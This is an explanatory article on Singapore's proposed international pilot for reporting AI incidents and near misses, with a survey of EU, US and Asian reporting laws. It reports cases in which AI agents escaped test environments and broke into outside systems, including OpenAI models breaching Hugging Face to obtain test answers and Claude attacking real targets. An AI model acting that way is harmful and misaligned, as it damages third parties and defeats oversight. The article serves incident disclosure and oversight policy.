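# Singapore's proposal for an international pilot on reporting AI incidents

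## What did Singapore's prime minister propose?

On 28 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for reporting artificial intelligence (AI) incidents. He made the proposal at a virtual leaders' meeting on frontier AI safety hosted by Norway and Finland. Countries and other parties that chose to join would share reports of serious AI failures, including dangerous events that caused no harm, so that others could prevent a repeat. The proposal is short and leaves most of the design to be worked out.

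The meeting involved the European Commission and 22 countries, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). The same number had signed the September Call, a joint declaration that the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The leaders' agenda ranged from managing risk to common rules on AI safety. Wong's proposal concerned one narrow part of it, how governments and companies learn what has gone wrong elsewhere.

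### Terms, and an invented case

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system leads to harm. Laws define the term differently, and some definitions are much narrower. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, because of luck or because someone stepped in. Under these definitions a near miss is not an incident, so the "incident reporting" pilot Wong described would cover more than incidents.

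A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developer is the company or laboratory that builds and trains it. A user organisation, or "deployer" in EU law, is a business, government body or other organisation that uses someone else's model. A bank that buys access to a model and runs its customer service on it is a user organisation, no matter how much of its own software it has built around the model.

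The difference between an incident and a near miss can come down to a few minutes. In an invented example, a public agency uses an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks in other software instead of only answering questions. The agent runs on a frontier model from a developer abroad. An employee tells it to merge duplicate entries in the agency's records and remove files that nobody needs. The agent finds the agency's backups, treats them as duplicates because they are identical to files held elsewhere, and starts deleting them. A clerk sees the backup store shrinking and cuts off the agent's access. Most of the backups survive, the live records are intact, and nobody outside the office notices.

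If the clerk had been at lunch and a disk had failed that week, the agency would have lost records permanently. It is also debatable whether the agent malfunctioned, since it had permission to delete files and the backups were literally duplicates. The agency would still want to know whether the same thing had happened to anyone else, and other agencies with similar agents would want to hear about it.

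### Why Wong wants reports from users

Wong's argument starts from the claim that knowledge of how safe frontier models are comes from the companies that build them, although many other organisations, public and private, use them. AsiaOne reports this claim without qualification. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026), which paraphrases remarks that the Prime Minister's Office published, reports that developers supply much of the current information. This milder version is easier to defend because government institutes and independent evaluators also test models, though often with access that the developer grants.

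Developers do publish some of what they find. On 16 September, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in AI models, along with a new framework for tracking and disclosing such cases, according to AsiaOne. A government that relies on such disclosures knows only what the company has detected and decided to release. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, had raised the problem in May, when she told a conference on AI safety research that policymakers may have limited visibility of how AI systems work when those systems fail (Teo, 2026, *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*).

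The invented case shows why a developer might miss something that a user organisation sees. The developer would have at most a log of the agent's commands, which would look like ordinary file deletion. Only the agency knows that the files were backups and that nobody meant to remove them. But the agency cannot tell why the model treated backups as clutter, or whether many other customers have had the same trouble. Because each has information that the other lacks, there is reason to add users' reports to what developers publish, but not to replace either with the other.

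Wong's other premise concerns events that fall outside existing rules. "As users, we ourselves encounter serious failures or near misses", he told the meeting, and these can reveal significant risks "even if no actual harm has occurred". Wong was speaking for governments as customers of AI companies, with failures of their own to report, as well as regulators who receive reports from others. Such failures and near misses may fall below the reporting threshold, the level of harm or danger at which a rule requires someone to report an event. The clerk's agency could easily have no duty to tell anyone.

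It is unclear how often user organisations encounter failures of this kind. Neither press account reports Wong giving a figure, and a reliable one would be hard to produce because events that nobody has to report leave few records outside the organisation where they happened. Wong's premise is plausible, but the best evidence for or against it would have to come from something like the pilot. If participants looked hard for near misses over a year and found only a handful, that would count against his reasoning.

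Wong said that lessons from serious incidents should not stay within one country or company. He compared this with international aviation, where incidents and near misses feed into safety standards. Organisations that use AI can already complain to their supplier, which can pass the complaint to the developer. The developer has strong commercial reasons to fix the fault, and may well do so. But other users may be running the same model under similar permissions, and they won't hear about the fault unless the developer chooses to warn them.

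### The steps of the pilot

Wong proposed that interested parties and countries start by agreeing on a common set of incident categories and on the information they would share. Sorting reported events into the same categories would let participants compare reports from different places. Without shared categories, one country could file the invented case under "data loss" and another under "agent exceeded its instructions", while a third left it out because the agency lost nothing that mattered. The three countries' combined figures would then be of little use.

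Participants would also have to agree on what information to share. The date of an event and the name of the model should be easy to agree on. The employee's exact instruction, the agent's permissions and the agency's identity are more sensitive, but another organisation would need them to check whether it has the same weakness.

Participants would next explore how to collect and exchange the information securely. Wong named no system for this. Collection happens inside a country, where a clerk or a manager has to know whom to tell, while exchange happens between countries that may only partly trust each other. In the wording that AsiaOne quotes, "participating countries" do both. This most naturally means that each government would gather reports at home and pass some of them on, although a single shared inbox would also fit the words. Security matters because, as in the invented case, a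 report that an agency's AI agent can delete its backups is useful both to other agencies and to anyone planning to extort money from that one.

The participants would then use the trial to "test what works, identify the practical difficulties, and build confidence". They would consider a wider framework only after that, and Wong did not promise one. EconoTimes describes the later decision as one about whether a broader arrangement is workable, so the pilot could end with the conclusion that it is not.

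The pilot is far less than Wong had asked for earlier the same month. On 12 October he called for an independent global watchdog that could audit AI systems and gradually tighten requirements, according to Zaidi's *PM Wong calls for an independent global body to oversee AI policies* (2026). The pilot has no auditor and sets no requirements for AI systems. It would not by itself give anyone the power to stop a model that keeps deleting backups, so it does little directly for the principle Wong set out in September, that AI "must always remain under human control and oversight", quoted in AsiaOne's *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control* (2026).

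Neither press account of the October meeting reports Wong linking the pilot to the watchdog. The pilot may be a first stage towards such a body, or simply the part that governments could start on soon. Remarks by Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state in Singapore, give some support to the second reading. Lee (2026), in *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*, covered a forum on 24 September at which Tan named incident reporting among the areas where countries with different approaches to regulation could still agree. That seems right, at least in that two governments can tell each other about a failed agent without first agreeing on how strictly to regulate the company behind it.

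### The conditions Wong attached

Participation and adoption would both be voluntary, EconoTimes reports. Presumably a country could join the work on common categories and later decline to use them. This makes it easier to join, but the reports would come only from those willing to send them. If one country sent ten reports and its neighbour sent none, that wouldn't show which had safer AI.

Wong also wanted any exchange to respect legitimate security and commercial sensitivities. How much gets shared would depend on what counts as legitimate and who decides. In the invented case, the agency might withhold the layout of its systems on security grounds, and the developer might object to the release of technical details about its model. If both succeeded, other agencies would learn only that an AI agent had deleted some files.

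Wong suggested that the signatories organise their cooperation into specific workstreams, with small groups of interested countries from different regions leading the development of practical tools and frameworks. This advice applied to their cooperation as a whole, of which incident reporting would be one part. The summary line of CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot* (2026) accordingly applies his phrase "practical and flexible approach" to AI governance in general. The pilot would also be small, according to "Recommendation for an AI safety reporting scheme" (a rough translation of the Tamil title), an article in the Singapore newspaper Tamil Murasu (2026).

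A small group can agree on categories faster than 22 governments can. Requiring the group to span regions helps prevent a scheme that fits only one legal system, but it also means more differences to resolve at the start. Wong also asked participants to build on and connect existing efforts instead of duplicating them. For the pilot, this would mean looking first at the categories and reporting forms that others have already written.

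### What Wong left open

Wong named no members beyond "interested parties" and countries, and set no minimum number. The pilot has no budget or start date. He also did not say who would host it, which matters because the host might hold other countries' accounts of their own failures. A pilot hosted by a ministry in one of the participating countries would be quick to set up but might put off governments that do not fully trust that ministry. An international organisation would raise fewer suspicions but probably take longer.

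The most consequential gap in the proposal is that it leaves the role of companies unclear. "Interested parties" seems to include more than governments, but the sentence about collecting and exchanging reports mentions only countries. If developers took part, they could investigate a fault, fix it and say whether it had occurred elsewhere. But user organisations might then be more guarded, since customers are often reluctant to describe their own mistakes in front of a supplier. If developers were left out, participants could still warn each other about the agent that deletes backups, but they would need another way to get the model changed.

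On 13 October K Shanmugam, the coordinating minister for national security, said that Singapore and several other countries had already approached frontier AI firms to seek more transparency and cooperation on future threats (AsiaOne, *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning*, 2026). Those talks are separate from the pilot and concern what developers tell governments, whereas the pilot would start from what users have seen. It is undecided whether either would use information from the other. The role of private businesses that use AI is also undecided. Wong counted them among the organisations with experience of these models but assigned them no task.

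The pilot's scope is also loose. Wong based his argument on the safety of frontier models, but the pilot would cover "AI incidents", which might or might not include failures in older or smaller models. The clerk in the invented case may not even know which model the agent runs on. It is also unclear what makes a near miss serious enough to report. One test would be the damage narrowly avoided, which in the invented case could mean years of public records. Another would be how likely the event is to recur elsewhere. By that test, even a trivial deletion might be worth reporting if thousands of offices had given their agents the same permissions.

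Whoever takes up the idea would have to settle these matters. After the meeting, Finland and Norway announced expert-level talks among interested countries, but they gave no timetable and did not say that anyone had accepted the pilot.

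## Why was it proposed in the autumn of 2026?

Wong made his proposal three months after two American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems during tests. In September a group of governments jointly called for control of frontier models, and around the same time Singapore's ministers argued for safeguards in a series of speeches. The leaders' meeting on 28 October gave Wong a chance to turn part of that argument into a plan. Teo had raised the underlying worry in May, before the disclosures, when speaking about how little policymakers may see when AI systems fail.

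### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which runs an online platform where programmers share AI models and data. The company later recovered records of about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July, according to a reconstruction by the blogger Dubach (2026). The agents reached internal credentials, a database and five customer datasets, among other things. Hugging Face's security team noticed them and shut them out. The company announced the intrusion on 16 July, when it did not yet know whose agents they were.

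On 21 July OpenAI (2026) identified them as its own. The company had been testing how well several models, one of them unreleased, could carry out cyberattacks, and had loosened their usual refusals to do so. The models got out of the closed test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. OpenAI's preliminary conclusion was that the models had gone to extreme lengths for the narrow goal of passing the test.

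OpenAI says that its security team discovered the unusual activity internally, but does not say when. Hugging Face had already begun containing the damage when the two companies' teams made contact. Twelve days passed between the first recorded action and OpenAI's statement. For the last five of those days, the public knew of an attack by AI agents but not which company's models had carried it out.

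Outsiders could check little of this at first. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more detail, because OpenAI's post gave only a basic overview of what the agents had done. Greg Brockman of OpenAI said the company was still investigating. Hugging Face could check more than anyone else outside OpenAI because it had its own records of what the agents did on its side. After OpenAI added details on 28 July, a second article in Fortune (2026) compared the two companies' accounts and noted that OpenAI had named a software product that Hugging Face had described only in general terms, a small difference that could be found only by comparing the two accounts.

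The public account of the incident also kept changing. Dubach recounts in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face's first announcement mentioned only limited internal datasets and service credentials. In the update of 28 July, OpenAI disclosed that the agents had used four accounts on four other online services, and that its models had accessed a few more accounts during other tests. Dubach also warns against reading too much into the reassuring findings. Hugging Face found that no altered software had reached its users, but that doesn't prove the agents lacked the access to alter any.

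The security firm CrowdStrike also helped OpenAI check its understanding of what the agents had done. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, agreed to assess the models' behaviour and to publish their findings along with the terms and scope of their work. That is a stronger check than a company's own account, although it depends on how much access the company grants.

At least one government was affected too. Lee reports that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the breach happened in June, before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI did not mention a government website in its July post or the updates to it. Albanese later signed the September Call.

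### What Anthropic found in its own records

Two days after OpenAI's statement, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, among 141,006 test runs, staff found six in which Claude had entered the real systems of outside organisations. They counted these as three incidents because four of the runs involved the same organisation.

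The cause was more ordinary than at OpenAI. Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment, had misunderstood each other about internet access. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but the connection was open. Its task was to break into a fictional company's network, and when it came across real systems, it treated them as part of the exercise. In the most serious incident, it obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of an organisation's live data. In another, malicious code that Claude had put online ran on 15 real systems.

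The three models involved behaved differently once there were signs that the targets were real. The oldest recognised the signs and carried on. Another considered that the targets might be real but again concluded that everything was simulated, and the newest stopped. Anthropic finds this somewhat encouraging but cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

Anthropic's staff had identified all three incidents by 24 July. They notified the organisations on 27 July and published their account on 30 July, only a week after the review began. But the earliest incidents dated from April, at least twelve weeks before Anthropic told anyone affected. It reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

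Anthropic promised to release a lightly redacted transcript from one incident but withheld the others to protect the organisations concerned. It was also discussing a review with METR that would include access to all the transcripts.

This sequence is good evidence for Wong's view that lessons should not stay within one company. Anthropic had held the records of its earliest incidents since April, and it found them within two days of starting to look. It looked because another company had published an account of a similar failure. A public agency that read about the clerk and the disappearing backups might check its own agent's permissions in the same way. But the account shared in July was public, and it prompted a developer to act. A private exchange among governments would have had the same effect only if one of them had passed the warning to Anthropic.

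The incidents give weaker support to Wong's case for reports from users. Hugging Face and the other organisations had no part in the tests that went wrong, so a pilot open only to user organisations might have excluded their reports. The two organisations that Anthropic reached could not have reported an intrusion they hadn't noticed. Both developers were also testing models without some of the protections that accompany a public release, and ordinary customers would not normally encounter models in that state. July's events explain why governments were paying attention by the autumn, but not, on their own, why Wong wanted to hear from customers.

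### OpenAI's disclosure framework

On 16 September, eight weeks after its first statement about Hugging Face, OpenAI introduced the disclosure framework that accompanied its six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. The framework covers misalignment, which is model behaviour that departs from what the developer intends. AsiaOne's examples include new ways for models to act without authorisation, coordinate with other models or evade oversight. OpenAI promised to track, investigate and disclose such cases.

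A standing framework should make disclosure more regular than emergency blog posts do, though OpenAI still chooses what to release. AsiaOne gives no dates for the six events and mentions no outside check on them, so its readers cannot tell who noticed each one or how long OpenAI took to disclose it. By contrast, after the Hugging Face intrusion, at least one other company had its own records.

The framework also covers less than Wong wanted participants to share. Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, because Claude had pursued its assigned task under a false belief about where it was. A developer with a framework like OpenAI's could reasonably have left them out. It could also leave out the agent that deleted backups, since that agent was acting within its permissions. That incident would still matter to the agency that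 nearly lost its records, however it was classified.

### The September Call

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway initiated the September Call, which leaders published on 21 September during the UN General Assembly in New York. The leaders wrote that they had recently seen AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards" and gaining unauthorised access to real-world systems. This description closely fits the July disclosures, though the text names no company.

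The signatories called on companies to develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to judge the risks. They called on governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, strengthen transparency, and make sure that countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They called on UN member states to build on existing international mechanisms and to explore creating an institution that would set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds.

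The leaders' demand on governments includes "shared reporting of serious safety incidents" as one example of greater transparency. In the text that Finland's president published, they did not define a serious safety incident or say who should report to whom, and they did not mention near misses or failures that users encounter. On 28 October Wong therefore added detail to a request he had already signed, and broadened it.

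The Call is a political statement, and the governments that signed it took on no legal duty to share reports. The leaders asked for mandatory testing, but their wording on the institution was only to "explore creating" it. Press accounts sometimes make the Call sound firmer than this. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, describes it as a call for binding international oversight by governments.

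The first list, dated 21 September, has 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister are both on it. Wong signed for Singapore, and the other signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan. The list stayed open, and later counts are higher. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission on 22 September. By 29 October, AsiaOne counted 22 countries and the Commission.

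The United States and China were not among the signatories. Stanciuc reports that the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed either as of 22 September. That week, however, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the UK's coming presidency of the G20.

These absences limit what the group can do about developers. OpenAI and Anthropic are both American, and the United States had not joined. The signatories can set conditions for companies that sell in their own markets, which gives the European Union more leverage than Singapore. Mandatory testing of every frontier model before release would need the cooperation of countries that had not signed. Incident reporting is easier to start because it does not depend on the United States or China.

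### What Singapore's ministers had been saying

Singapore had begun making its own case a few days before the Call. In a LinkedIn post on 17 September, Teo compared AI with civil aviation. She wrote that air travellers expect to arrive safely because of the work that goes into building and maintaining aircraft and managing airports and airspace, all under "hundreds, if not thousands of standards and regulations". She argued that civil aviation would never have grown without such assurances and that AI would need similar arrangements in time, according to AsiaOne's *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026).

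Teo and Wong both compared AI with aviation, but they drew on different parts of it. Teo's argument, summed up in the headline of CNA's *AI needs aviation-style safeguards to build trust as adoption grows* (2026), was about the standards, maintenance and trained staff that make people willing to board a plane. Wong's remarks on 28 October took up a narrower part of aviation's practice, the study of incidents and near misses. Someone could agree with Teo that AI needs rules and still doubt that collecting reports of failures would help much.

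Teo acknowledged that safeguards for AI were still taking shape. She pointed to Singapore's existing work, including its AI Safety Institute and its testing initiative AI Verify, and said that no country could tackle AI safety alone. In April, two Singapore agencies had proposed an international standard for testing generative AI. Ng Cher Pong, the head of one of the agencies, said that standards help governments, laboratories and the organisations that deploy AI to "speak the same language". The first step of Wong's pilot, agreeing on incident categories, is similar work.

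In his remarks of 24 September on common ground between countries, Tan Kiat How grouped incident reporting with how to evaluate models and when extra safeguards should apply. Lee quotes him as saying, "We need communication channels that remain open, even when competition is intense." Tan was speaking at a forum run by an organisation that promotes ties between Singapore and China, three days after the publication of a Call that China had not signed. He may have hoped that China would share incident reports even if it stayed away from the rest, though Lee does not report him saying so.

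Two days later Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, went much further and proposed at the UN that countries explore a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. Like the one on climate change, this would be a broad treaty that sets principles and leaves details for later. Balakrishnan also suggested that the world may need an institution to set common technical standards for AI, and named two models for it: the International Telecommunication Union, which oversees global telecommunications, and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The minister said it was too late to call for a halt to AI development, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake.

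By October the subject had reached business audiences in Singapore. At two conferences on 7 October, investors and policymakers who had once worried mainly about inflated share prices also worried about autonomous systems slipping out of human control, according to AsiaOne's *Existential threats join bubble fears as AI mood sobers at Singapore forums* (2026). The next day Wong told the Forbes Global CEO Conference that Singapore must seize the opportunity in AI before a market correction. Wong also discussed how countries should deal with the risk of powerful, autonomous AI systems going rogue, according to CNA's *‘No boom is forever’* (2026).

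AsiaOne explains the loose phrase "going rogue" as an AI acting beyond the task it was given. The OpenAI agents fit that description well, but Anthropic's incidents fit it less well because Claude was trying to do its task and attacked the wrong targets. A reporting scheme limited to rogue AI would start with a dispute over which failures qualified, and it might exclude many of the everyday failures that Wong later asked users to report.

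### The pilot and the watchdog

On 12 October, at a conference held by the Singapore bank DBS, Wong called for the independent global watchdog. Zaidi reports a call for a single international body. According to AsiaOne's *Reskilling and upskilling workers amid AI adoption* (2026), Wong acknowledged that a binding global framework might be realistic only over time, so he wanted practical steps at once, such as independent governing boards and mandatory audits for frontier developers. Both accounts could describe the same plan, in which a new body starts with audits and acquires binding powers later. Neither account mentions incident reporting.

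Sixteen days later, Wong proposed a pilot smaller than even the immediate steps on that list. The September Call offers the simplest explanation of how the pilot and the watchdog fit together. Wong had signed both its demand for an international institution, which a watchdog would answer, and its demand that governments share reports of serious incidents, which the pilot would answer. A government can work on one without waiting for the other, so the pilot doesn't imply that he had given up on the watchdog.

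Audits and incident reporting also need agreement from different people. An auditor needs access to a developer's models and records, and if the audit is mandatory, a government with authority over the developer has to require it. For most of the leading companies, that government is the United States or China. The Online Citizen's *Wong positions Singapore as AI application hub as global order fractures* (2026) reports that in June Wong called agreement between those two on AI governance "a tall order" in the near term, although he found it encouraging that AI safety had come up at a summit of their presidents. The pilot needs a few willing governments and some organisations prepared to describe what went wrong, so it could begin while the question of the watchdog remains unresolved.

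If a watchdog were created, the pilot's results would help its auditors decide what to look for. For example, if a dozen agencies in different countries reported that their agents had treated backups as clutter, the auditors could test new models for that fault before release. The participating governments would also have agreed on categories, and their officials would already know one another. But the pilot would not automatically lead to a watchdog, and the "wider framework" that Wong mentioned on 28 October may have meant only a larger version of the reporting scheme.

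A modest scheme can also hinder a stronger one. A government that disliked the idea of a watchdog could join the pilot and argue that it was already doing its part. Wong's remarks suggest that he wants gradual progress. "I think we should just keep taking practical steps forward," he said on 12 October, adding that the aim was to make frontier development safe without stifling innovation. But one participant's intentions would not determine how the others used the pilot.

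### Why a country of users would want reports

Singapore's ministers have given several reasons for international cooperation on AI safety, only some of which concern incident reports. The most specific was Wong's argument on 28 October about the failures that users encounter. Teo's reason was trust, which she called "an essential requirement for a technology to be regularly relied upon". Balakrishnan wanted any lasting arrangement to give every state a meaningful stake, including those without the most advanced models or the most money. This last reason fits the pilot well, because a country can contribute useful reports without having a frontier developer of its own.

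Other likely motives have to be inferred. Singapore's economic plans depend heavily on AI that other countries build. On 12 October, Wong described Singapore's value as an open system that AI firms from around the world can plug into (Devaraj, 2026, *S’pore seeks to be a better society enabled by AI*). Tan had argued in September that Singapore should become "exceptionally good" at turning AI capability into economic and social value, rather than try to accumulate capacity. Tan compared this with Singapore's rise as a financial centre, which came about because foreign companies and investors could operate there with confidence.

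A country with that strategy will run many foreign models in its banks and public agencies and cannot repair faults in them, so it has an interest in hearing early about faults that have appeared elsewhere. Teo came close to connecting this interest to incident reporting when she tied trust in AI to Singapore's ambition to be an AI hub, but the ministers did not make the link explicitly.

Another reason is Singapore's small size. A small country gains more from pooling incident reports than a large one, which could find patterns in its own records. Suppose that a fault affects one user organisation in 5,000 each year. A country with 10,000 such organisations would expect two cases and might put both down to bad luck. Twenty countries of that size would expect about 40 between them, enough for someone to notice a pattern, provided that most cases get reported and the countries describe them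 in comparable terms. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to any rare fault.

Joint reports might also give Singapore more bargaining power with suppliers. Shanmugam said on 13 October that the government was already asking frontier developers for more transparency. A developer can treat a complaint from one small customer as a local problem, perhaps caused by the customer's own settings, but would find the same complaint from eight governments harder to dismiss. This motive is speculative, since Wong presented the pilot as a way to learn from failures, not as a source of bargaining power.

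Diplomatic standing may also have played a part. In May, Teo said that Singapore did not take lightly the privilege of hosting international dialogue on AI safety. The country chairs ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, in 2027. But the ASEAN work that Wong named as a priority on 12 October was on digital trade, so there is little reason to think he designed the pilot with the chairmanship in mind.

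Judging by what happened in July, faster disclosure by developers would help a country in Singapore's position at least as much as user reports, because OpenAI and Anthropic held records that nobody else had. Singapore cannot on its own compel American companies to disclose faster, but it can ask its own ministries and businesses what has gone wrong and offer the answers to others in return for theirs.

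That offer has a drawback for a country that presents itself as a safe place to use AI. If Singapore reported its failures candidly while rival hubs kept quiet, it might look worse than they did, at least to investors who simply counted reports. Foreign AI firms might also dislike governments sharing information about their products' faults. Wong's insistence on voluntary participation and respect for commercial sensitivities would ease both problems, and may be partly intended to do so.

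## What must already be reported, and what is left out?

AsiaOne reports Wong as saying that the failures and near misses users encounter might not trigger existing rules. He is right about most such cases. The European Union and California have laws in force that require developers of frontier models to report serious incidents, and a similar law in New York starts on 1 January 2027. These laws put the duty mainly on developers, and most of their triggers require serious harm, though a few do not. An older EU law on cybersecurity comes closer to covering the near misses of ordinary users than any of the new AI laws.

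The main duties in December 2026 were as follows.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Trigger | Deadline | Near misses | User organisations | Reports abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems; likely to take effect from December 2027) | Provider of the system | National authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | No, but a separate duty covers some risks | Partly | Shared within the EU; outside it, only under a confidentiality arrangement |
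| EU AI Act, Article 55, and Code of Practice (in force) | Developer of a model with systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The same harms; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | No, but a cybersecurity breach need not injure anyone | No | As above |
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services | Injury from stolen models or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Only some cases of deception | No duty, but may report | No foreign recipient named |
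| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developer | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Close to California's | 72 hours | As in California | No | No dedicated route |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act (in force) | Operators of systems trained with the most computing power | Ministry of Science and ICT | None for single events; operators submit the results of their risk management | None for single events | No | No | No dedicated route |
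| Japan, AI Promotion Act (in force) | Nobody | – | None | None | No | No | – |
| China, cybersecurity incident measures (in force) | Operators of networks | Cyberspace, police or sector authorities | Incidents above a set severity, including software failures | 1 to 4 hours | No | Yes | No dedicated route |
| Singapore, Cybersecurity Act (in force) | Owners of critical computer systems | Commissioner of Cybersecurity | Certain unauthorised acts that harm or endanger a system's security | 2 hours | Sometimes | Yes, if they own such a system | No dedicated route |

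### The EU's rule for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. One, in Article 73, covers high-risk systems, such as AI that helps decide who gets a job or a welfare benefit, or that serves as a safety component in machinery. This duty falls on the provider, the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A bank that builds its own customer-service system could therefore count as its provider, even if another company developed the model inside it.

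The EU's AI Act, as amended in July 2026, counts a malfunction as a serious incident only if it directly or indirectly leads to one of four results: death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; serious harm to property or the environment; or a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights. The amended text appears in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

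This covers more than physical injury. A recruitment system that unlawfully rejected older applicants could qualify under the fundamental-rights category. But one of the four results must actually have happened. The infrastructure category requires disruption that is both serious and irreversible, so a power cut that engineers repaired within an hour might not qualify.

A provider must report as soon as it has established that its system probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after it learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must also investigate the incident, and until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause.

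National authorities must then notify the European Commission immediately. For incidents above the threshold, the EU has therefore legislated for something like the cross-border exchange that Wong wants, and it is mandatory for all 27 member states. Under the July amendments, a company that develops both the model and the high-risk system built on it will usually report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the most powerful models. The AI Office must pass the information to the member state where the provider or its legal representative is located. If a system failed in Portugal and the provider's representative was in Ireland, the Act would entitle Ireland's authority, not Portugal's, to be told.

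The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) says that one purpose of the reporting duty is to help authorities identify harmful patterns early. Reports of near misses would help with this, but the definition of a serious incident excludes them. An authority could receive its first report about a faulty system only after the fault had seriously harmed someone, even if the provider knew that staff had caught it in time on a dozen earlier occasions.

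Article 26 of the Act partly fills this gap. A user organisation that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider and the authorities. It must also tell them, and stop using the system, if it has reason to think that normal use may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, whether or not anyone has been harmed. A hospital whose nurses noticed that an AI system kept ranking urgent patients as minor cases would probably have to report it, even if the nurses had corrected every error. This second duty is the clearest exception to Wong's claim, but it applies only to high-risk systems and depends on the hospital recognising a continuing risk rather than a single slip.

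None of this is likely to have practical effect before late 2027. The European Commission expected the rules to apply from August 2026 when it put the draft guidance out for consultation, but it then proposed a delay. According to FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Implementation Faces Further Delays as August 2026 Deadline Approaches*, the rules would start under that proposal no later than 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The amended Act fits this timetable, giving the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how providers should monitor high-risk systems after sale. The original deadline, which was for a template, was in February 2026.

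### The EU's rule for the most powerful models

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are broadly the same as frontier models. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must track serious incidents and report relevant information about them and possible remedies to the AI Office without undue delay. This duty has applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could enforce it only from 2 August 2026.

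The Act's wording leaves an awkward gap because Article 55 binds the developers of models, but the Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction of an AI system. A model becomes part of a system only when someone builds a product around it. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, supplies some of the missing detail. The Code is voluntary, but following it is one way for a developer to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it.

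The Code's deadlines mostly follow those for high-risk systems, but the Code adds a category for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, model theft and models copying themselves out of the developer's control. Developers have five days to send a first report on these, even if nobody was injured. The July intrusions seem to fit this category. Anthropic had identified all three of its incidents by 24 July, so if they counted as serious, a first report would have been due by 29 July. OpenAI has not given a discovery date, so any deadline for its report can't be calculated.

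Signatories also promise to look for incidents outside their own records, such as in press reports and incident databases, and to tell users and other outsiders how to report incidents to them. A user organisation's experience can therefore reach the AI Office through the developer. But the organisation has no duty to report it, and the developer decides whether it amounts to a serious incident. Most near misses that users described to the developer would not reach the AI Office.

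The EU could share some of the reports it receives with other countries. Article 78 of the Act requires authorities to protect confidential information, but allows them to exchange it with foreign regulators that have agreed to adequate confidentiality arrangements. If the EU joined Wong's pilot, it could contribute reports received under the Act if it had such an arrangement with the other participants or removed the confidential parts first.

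### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

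Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident under SB 53 require actual harm. One is unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, that results in death or bodily injury. Another is loss of control of a model with the same result. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, meaning a single incident that has killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or caused more than a billion dollars in damage. If a thief copied a frontier model's weights but nobody had yet been hurt, SB 53 would not require the developer to report it, whereas the EU's Code would require a report within five days.

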